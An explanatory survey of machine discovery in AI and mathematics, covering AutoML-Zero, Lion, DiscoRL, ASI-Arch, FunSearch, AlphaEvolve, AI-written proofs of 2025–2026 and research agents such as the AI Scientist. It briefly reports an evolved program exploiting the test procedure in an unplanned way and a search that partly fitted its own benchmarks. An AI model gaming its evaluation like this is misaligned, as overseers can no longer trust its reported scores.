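The main search started from empty programs. In each cycle it took ten programs at random, copied the best one and changed the copy, for example by inserting an instruction or replacing one of an instruction's inputs. It then discarded the oldest program in the population. The tasks were so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

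Good programs were much rarer than good cells. Only one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed one, even on a simple linear task where only the necessary operations were available and the length of each function was fixed. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and only evolution succeeded on harder ones.

In one experiment the data came from small "teacher" networks, and evolution produced a program that could learn to imitate them. In plain words, its two main functions are:

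```
Predict:
    hidden     = weights1 × input
    active     = hidden, with negative numbers changed to 0
    prediction = sum of (active × weights2)

Learn:
    on       = 1 where hidden is positive, 0 elsewhere
    error    = correct answer − prediction
    step     = learning rate × error × on
    weights1 = weights1 + outer product of (step × weights2) and input
    weights2 = weights2 + step
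```

This is a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The program corrects the first layer by passing the error back through the weights of the second, which is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

The evolved version is slightly wrong. The exact correction to a weight in the second layer is proportional to the active value that the weight multiplies. If two active values are 3 and 0.5, the weight for the first should change six times as much as the weight for the second, but the evolved program changes both equally. It still works because both changes are in the right direction.

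Real and colleagues put quotation marks around "invents" when they describe this result, and they are right to be careful. They allowed only the operations that such a network uses and fixed the functions at the right lengths, with three instructions in Predict and nine in Learn. This is a good deal of help, comparable to telling BACON to look at sines. They also had to supply many different teachers, because with a single teacher the evolved program stored that teacher's weights and had no need to learn.

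### What evolved

The later experiments had fewer restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and the main task was to distinguish two kinds of picture, with each picture compressed into at most 256 numbers. From the simplest experiment to the most demanding, evolution produced these techniques:

| Task | What evolved | Already known? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear data | Linear model with gradient descent | Yes |
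| Teacher networks | Two-layer network with backpropagation | Yes |
| Two kinds of picture | Multiplying parts of the input together | Yes |
| Two kinds of picture | Gradients scaled to a length of 1 | Yes |
| Two kinds of picture | Adding up the weights from all training steps | Yes, as averaging |
| Two kinds of picture | Random noise added to the input | Yes |
| Very few examples | Random noise inside the network | Yes |
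| Little time to train | A learning rate that falls over time | Yes |
| Ten kinds of picture | A learning rate computed from the average weight | No precedent given |

The best program distinguished between two kinds of picture with 84.06 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.22 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65 per cent for a linear model. It also beat both on three other sets of pictures. These comparisons with simple methods are fair, but the best picture classifiers of the time relied on techniques that AutoML-Zero could not represent.

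The evolved program combines its weights in an unusual way. At the end of Predict, it replaces its current weights with the sum of all its past weights, and at the start of Learn it changes them back. This makes no difference during training, when the two functions alternate, but Learn never runs during testing, so the program then predicts with the sum. (The average would give the same predictions, since dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which class is chosen.) Nobody had planned for programs to use the test procedure this way, and it is a little like Eurisko's use of the rule about crew sizes.

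The technique in the last row of the table is the best candidate for a new idea. It appeared in 24 of 30 runs with ten image classes and in none of 30 with two, so it didn't arise by chance. But Real and colleagues say they don't know why it helps. Until someone explains it, other researchers can copy the technique but can't easily tell when to use it.

### How neutral was the search space?

The "Zero" in AutoML-Zero refers to the aim of supplying as little as possible, but people still supplied a lot. The operations they supplied make neural networks easy to write. For example, taking the larger of a number and zero is a standard step in a network, and the outer product computes the correction to a whole table of weights in one instruction. The three functions also build in supervised learning, in which a program predicts, receives the correct answer and adjusts.

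Other choices excluded useful techniques. Programs process one example at a time, so they can't use batch normalization, which needs several at once. They also can't define their own loops or functions, so evolution would have to find each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Attention, a central part of modern language models, is a harder test because sentences vary in length. For each word, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It then compares the query of the current word with the keys of the words so far, and its output is

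Σ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ),

where the sums run over those words. A word has more influence if its key matches the query.

AutoML-Zero can't express this in a single program that works for sentences of every length. Its list of operations includes exp for single numbers, so a program could write out the sums for a sentence of, say, three words. But each extra word would need more instructions and memory, and both are fixed before the program sees any data. Someone would also have to change the input, which is a single vector of fixed length.

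A simplified version does fit, if someone supplies the words one at a time. Memory persists between examples, so Predict could keep a matrix M and run two steps for every word:

M = M + outer product of v and k
output = M × q

The output equals Σ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ, which is attention without the exponential and the division. Researchers call this linear attention, and it works for a text of any length because M never grows. AutoML-Zero had the operations for it in 2020, although the main experiment allowed only three matrices and a full version needs more. But the tasks contained no sequences, so evolving linear attention would not have improved a program's performance. The choice of tasks can therefore rule out a discovery as effectively as the choice of operations.

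### Lion: a better optimizer, tidied up by people

A more practical search started from AdamW, the usual choice of optimizer, which already worked well. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved new programs from AdamW, allowing 45 mathematical functions. They had also tried over two million random programs, but none came close to AdamW.

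The evolved programs had to train small networks in under 20 minutes on one chip. Many programs kept improving on these small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising ones on progressively larger networks and kept those that still did well. The search used about 3,000 chip-days.

The program they chose still had unnecessary steps after software had removed the lines that did nothing. The researchers then simplified it by hand:

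- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine, because the next training step overwrote its result.
- They deleted two other operations after finding that the program worked as well without them.
- They replaced m/√(m²) with the sign of m, which is +1 or −1.
- They combined two running averages into one.

The result is Lion. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of past gradients and combines it with the latest gradient g:

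step = sign of (0.9m + 0.1g)
new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

The weight then moves by a fixed amount in the opposite direction to the step, apart from a small extra term that keeps weights from growing too large. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, the combination is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so the step is +1, as it would be if the combination were 25.

The simplification changed the algorithm slightly. The product of the evolved constants, 0.899 and 1.109, is about 0.997, so the evolved program keeps about 99.7 per cent of the old average at each step. Rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 lowers this to 99 per cent, so the influence of old gradients fades about three times as fast in Lion.

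Lion is also close to signSGD, a hand-designed optimizer that already used the sign. Lion differs by weighting the latest gradient more heavily when it chooses a step than when it updates its average. The search could find this difference because its designers let the program change how the average was kept. AutoML methods that searched only for a formula to combine given quantities could not have found it.

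Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per weight instead of two. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 2 percentage points on a standard image-recognition test. On their largest text dataset, they found that Lion matched Adafactor, another common optimizer, in perplexity and did slightly better on average in other language tests. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Its value for training the largest language models is less clear. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns that a rule discovered on small tasks needs careful testing at full scale.

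### DiscoRL: predictions whose meaning nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Most methods make the agent predict a quantity that people defined, such as the total reward it can expect from its current position. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) described it as an open question whether a program could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

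Their later system, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its learning rule is a neural network trained across many agents and games. The agents make some predictions with no preset meaning, and the rule determines what they come to represent. *disco rl*, the project's web page (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), reports that these predictions carry information about upcoming events, such as a large reward or a time when the agent will be unsure what to do.

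*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that one version of the discovered rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari video games. It also worked on three sets of games not used in its training, which is better evidence that the rule is general. A version trained on more varied games did even better.

DiscoRL has the strongest claim to a new concept among the systems in this section, because its designers left room for a quantity they had not defined. But researchers can describe what they have identified of that quantity so far in familiar terms, such as reward and uncertainty. Its full meaning is spread across a network's weights, as it was for the variables that networks learned from videos of pendulums. Lion is a much more modest result, but a person can write it on one line and reason about it.

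### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

ASI-Arch also searches for architectures, but language models write the designs. Like AlphaEvolve, it has a language model revise programs, tests the results and builds on the best. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,773 experiments and 105 new "state-of-the-art" architectures. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the paper under its original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which compares the work to the program that beat the world's best Go players.

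Xu and colleagues say that ASI-Arch, unlike earlier architecture search, has no fixed search space. It writes general-purpose code, so in principle it could produce almost any design. But it started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed network that uses linear attention, and it could consult notes on about 100 papers in the field. A language model sorted the ideas behind the 105 designs by origin, attributing 48.6 per cent to the papers, 44.8 per cent to earlier experiments and only 6.6 per cent to the system's own originality. Most of the best designs combine familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information passes through.

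The count of 105 sounds more impressive than it is. In the first round of small tests, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs passed as better than DeltaNet, or 76 per cent, so this was not a demanding standard. About 150 of them went on to a larger test, where 105 reached what Xu and colleagues call the state of the art. They then trained five designs at a still larger size. The table gives average accuracy for the best and worst of these five and for two hand-designed networks:

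| Network | Tests used during the search | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| ASI-Arch, best of five | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| ASI-Arch, worst of five | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, nearly three times Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet. Its lead is 1.52 points on the tests used during the search but only 0.25 on the new ones. This suggests that the search had partly adapted to those tests, although Xu and colleagues take the smaller lead as evidence that it had not. The worst of the five designs is slightly behind Mamba2 overall.

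The new networks also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. The extra time and memory could instead be used to train DeltaNet for longer or make it larger, and the paper's main comparison doesn't test whether it would then perform as well.

The evidence that the search process itself helped is better. ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program, each made 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-Arch got a usable result in 37 per cent of its attempts, against 8 per cent for OpenEvolve, and its best designs also scored higher. Rules drawn from the 105 designs improved three other kinds of network, one of them by about 2 points. A comparison with random changes to DeltaNet would still be useful, since random search did so well in earlier architecture searches.

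### Has a discovered design reached the leading models?

Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't easily check them for designs found by search. The best-documented case in open models is a small one, the activation function Swish. An activation function is the simple function that a network applies between its weighted sums. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found Swish by automated search in 2017, and its basic form is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Meta's Llama models have used it, and so did the networks that ASI-Arch modified. But Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already described the same basic function in 2016 and named it SiLU. The search therefore rediscovered the function, though it also helped to show how useful it was.

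## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026

AutoML-Zero evolved programs by changing them at random. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced as a way to make discoveries in mathematics and computer science, uses a large language model to make the changes. By late 2026, general-purpose language models were also writing whole proofs, some for problems that had been open for decades. These results go far beyond the conjectures of AM and Graffiti, but solving an old problem does not always require a new concept.

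### A larger cap set

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch's best-known result, which concerns cap sets. A point here is a list of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers in each position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. For n = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no larger one exists. For n = 8, there are 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, so nobody can try every collection.

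People wrote most of the program that builds the sets. It sorts the points by a priority score, then goes through them in order and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The result is always a cap set, and only its size depends on the scores. FunSearch rewrites the function that assigns them:

1. It shows the language model some of the best functions so far.
2. The model writes a new function.
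3. The evaluator runs the whole program with this function and counts the points in the cap set.
4. Functions that score well join the collection from which FunSearch draws its next examples.

Suppose the function gives a point lower priority the more 2s it contains. For n = 2, the program first adds the four points without a 2, then rejects all the others, because each would complete a line. For n = 8, the same function gives 2⁸ = 256 points. The largest cap set people had found for n = 8 has 496 points, and FunSearch found a function that gives 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so to check the result, a computer only has to confirm that the third point is not in the set for any of the 130,816 pairs.

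The set of 512 points was new, but the definition of a cap set, the building procedure and the measure of success were not. Still, people can learn more from a short program than from a list of 512 points, and the researchers used the program to work out an explicit construction of the set. They also studied a program for related sets, which serve as building blocks for cap sets in much higher dimensions. The researchers noticed that one of the related sets FunSearch had produced stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any of four groups of three. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them reach higher dimensions and raise the proven growth rate of cap sets from about 2.217ⁿ to 2.220ⁿ.

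The language model was trained on a vast number of human-written programs, so its changes to a long program are probably much more likely to make sense than Lenat's small edits to long Lisp rules were.

### AlphaEvolve's record on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same loop to code in any programming language. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person gives it instructions, a first program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then samples stored programs, has language models change them, and stores the correct programs with the highest scores. It can also keep the programs varied, for example by evolving several groups separately.

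One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. When AlphaEvolve's method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. The algorithm is new but of a familiar kind, and other families of methods already had much lower exponents.

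Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the results:

| Result | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the best known solution | 23 | 34% |
| As good as the best known solution | 36 | 54% |
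| Worse than the best known solution | 8 | 12% |

It is impressive that one system matched the best known solution on so many different problems, but this is only weak evidence of discovery, because the language model may have learned some of those solutions from its training data. The 23 improvements are better evidence. They include new bounds for a version of the Kakeya problem, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

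People supplied more than the 67 problem statements. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that the system seemed to work better when the prompts included encouragement such as "You can do this", though his team did not know why.

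### Erdős problems

AlphaEvolve needs a problem in which a program can score partial success, for example by measuring the size of a cap set. Partial success is harder to score in a proof, because one serious mistake may make the whole proof worthless. Much of the early work on proofs by language models concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website.

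The first big announcement, in October 2025, was mistaken. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed. His website marked a problem "open" if he did not know of a solution. Colton had made much the same mistake with refactorable numbers.

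In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given n points in the plane. With four points, a square gives four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above 0 it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed ε. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca points out that the original proof did not calculate ε and that the true growth rate is still unknown. It could be as high as n^(4/3), the upper limit mathematicians had already proved.

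Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Bloom chose 68 important and difficult problems from the 652 still open on his website. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this standard. A model had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing.

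GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Having to use Lean made the test harder. The unit-distance proof, for example, is 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. Counting all attempts, it solved five problems:

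| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at these problems and in none of 172 attempts at the others. This suggests that it could solve a few of the problems but not most of them, although it might have solved more with further attempts or money. The solutions look cheap only if one already knows which problems to try, because all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

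Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Disproving this would require, for every such fraction, a set whose largest number falls below it. These sets would be new objects, but anyone who understood the question could understand what they were.

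The list was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large OpenAI release that month.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that it can. In the solution, a vortex spins faster as it tightens, while the fluid's total energy stays finite, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean.

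Gómez-Serrano says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians generally think the result is correct because the Lean code passes the computer's checks. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. People who hope to learn from the result will look for ideas in the paper, but its argument is not the one the computer checked.

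It is also unclear how much the system drew on unpublished human work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent months on closely related problems using OpenAI's tools, sometimes with unpublished drafts. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents looked at this work. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not at first rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that there is no evidence that the model learned from their private work. Outsiders can judge whether the proof is new to mathematics, but they cannot tell how much of it was new to the model without knowing what was in the training data.

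### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the International Business Times article *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, but the ratio can't be read as a success rate because OpenAI did not list the problems the model failed to solve.

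Two of the claims show the scale of the release:

- **The Riemann zeta function:** The Riemann hypothesis implies that this function has no zeros whose real part is above ½. Mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a region that becomes thinner and thinner as one moves up the complex plane. The new paper claims that there are none with a real part above ⅞, however far up one goes.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The new paper claims a method whose number of multiplications grows as n^2.25, while the previous record was about n^2.37. Doubling n would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 before and 7 with Strassen's method.

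The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the second result "staggering", according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), though nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the zeta result was one of a few exceptions to the standard procedure, and that people edited that paper to make it easier to read. OpenAI says it produced most of the others with a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until people can repeat the results with the model.

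Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 main results had a Lean proof at first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later gave the share as about 42 per cent. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. These numbers are small for such a large release, but specialists had not had time to check most of the papers without Lean proofs.

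More claims followed before mathematicians had time to absorb these. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists reviewed it. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists were still trying to understand it at the end of November.

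### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

Mathematicians have had the most time to study the unit-distance result. In a commentary that OpenAI requested, Timothy Gowers wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to its standard (quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Quanta Magazine calls the proof innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* says that the model cleverly applied existing ideas but did not break radically with earlier progress. These judgements are compatible. Applying familiar ideas to a problem where nobody had thought to use them is what Boden calls combinational creativity, and it can be very hard. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a colleague of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman goes further and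 credits the model with "original ingenious ideas".

This result is also the best evidence that people have taken up a machine's idea. Mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that it has inspired further work in both fields. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the improvements show that mathematicians understood the proof well enough to build on it.

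In *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports a comparison by Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney between two other results, both of which Alpöge obtained with AI. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a map defined by polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if its Jacobian determinant, a combination of its derivatives, is a non-zero constant. This is easy to see with one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant has the form ax + b, which one can invert. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample with more variables. Williamson says that mathematicians soon understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second result, a month later, was huge progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how it had been achieved. The counterexample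 was a new object that changed how specialists saw a problem, which is more than most of the programs in earlier sections achieved, although people had defined in advance what a counterexample would be.

Opinions of the later papers are mixed. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari finds some outstanding ideas in the October release but says the papers are badly written, do not credit earlier work properly and are sometimes wrong. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

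In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searches 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas, constructions and methods of proof, and tries to distinguish them from established tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional. A new lemma might become a standard tool, but only if other mathematicians find it useful in their own proofs.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof uses. Different AI proofs of a proposition are nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proof. The models are therefore not simply copying human proofs and seem to have habits of their own, but they have not changed the axioms of Euclid's geometry.

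Creating a new theory is a different kind of achievement from proving a conjecture. The October release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is, roughly, that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. Long before anyone claimed a proof, researchers had used it to work out how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. Khot had given the field a new question and a way to connect its results. If the proof is correct, the model has answered that question using a concept Khot had already introduced.

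A mathematician in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) makes a similar point about compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to develop new mathematics and ask the right questions. The mathematician believes current models could not have done this alone, but nobody has tested this opinion by giving a model only the knowledge of the early 2000s. Still, none of the mathematicians quoted here names a definition or theory that came from a machine proof and is now used by other researchers. Most of the proofs were only weeks or months old, so this may change.

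Some mathematicians worry that fast solutions could prevent new theories from developing. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Tao wrote that even a rumour about a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original research has reached its full potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). Calegari thinks the fear that AI will hollow out whole fields is exaggerated. He argues that solving a central problem marks the edge of what people know, and that chemistry continued after the periodic table.

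## Language-model agents that carry out machine-learning research

The mathematical results mostly answered questions that people had already stated, and a computer could check many of the proofs. Machine-learning researchers have less to guide them and must choose a question, design experiments that could answer it and decide whether the answer is worth publishing. Since 2024, several groups have built agents to do all of this. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser and a computer that runs code.

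### From an idea to a paper

One of the best-known research agents is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. Its task is much wider than that of ASI-Arch, which searches only for network architectures. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

1. The user names a subfield, and the system writes a growing collection of ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work.
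2. It writes code, runs the experiments, plots the results and takes notes.
3. It fills in a conference template section by section, and goes through 20 rounds of looking for papers to cite.
4. An Automated Reviewer, also built from language models, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision.

The first version started from code that people had written for a popular algorithm. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the first version's experiments were often short-sighted. The second version writes its own code and uses a tree search, which tries several variants of an experiment and continues from the most successful ones.

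The literature search in the first phase is the system's main check on novelty. Like Colton's search for refactorable numbers, it can miss an idea that someone published under another name.

The Automated Reviewer is a more lenient evaluator than its headline figure suggests. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on papers from 2025 with those of a real conference, and compared human reviewers with each other using an earlier experiment:

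| Reviewer | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48% | 17% |
| Automated | 83% | 52% |

Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer both have a balanced accuracy of about 66 per cent, the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers. But the human reviewers mostly erred by rejecting good papers, while the Automated Reviewer mostly erred by accepting bad ones. Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to compare language models, and found that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher with newer ones. The improvement may be real, but a high score from this reviewer is weak evidence that a particular paper is good.

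### One accepted paper out of three

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with all three. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

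The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reports that the accepted paper studied compositional regularization, a training penalty meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways. The paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 per cent. The team's researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

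People chose the workshop's theme and selected the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit the papers. The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* reports that the claims about automating the whole research process became more modest during peer review at *Nature*, which published the work in March 2026. The published version lists naive ideas, wrongly implemented methods and inaccurate citations among the common faults. It also acknowledges that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas comparable to science's great conceptual leaps.

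Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that acceptance by reviewers is poor evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the successes. Lu and colleagues avoided this by using one venue and reporting all three outcomes, but different reviewers could easily have rejected their one success, a borderline acceptance at a workshop.

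### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si and colleagues tested research ideas separately from the writing and coding. In their large blind study, expert reviewers rated ideas from human experts and from a language-model agent. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers judged the agent's ideas more novel than the human experts'.

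The group then checked whether the ideas led to better research. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), it recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
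|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

For effectiveness, the AI ideas went from scoring clearly higher than the human ideas (6.00 against 4.83) to scoring slightly lower (4.13 against 4.78). The second difference may be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

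The fall in effectiveness ratings is unsurprising, because reviewers could only guess how well an idea would work until someone tried it. The fall in novelty ratings is more surprising, since running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see how close an idea is to earlier work. The agent had also selected its ideas by how good they looked as proposals, so lower ratings after testing were likely. Whatever the cause, a high novelty rating for an untested proposal is not good evidence of a new concept.

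### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from projects that human researchers had spent months on but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers knew the subject well enough to judge the results. They set the question and graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has changed in character from the data a model was given, using a model called TabPFN. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its language-model use and a separate budget for experiments. The authors rejected both papers:

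| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their results. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. People intervened only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

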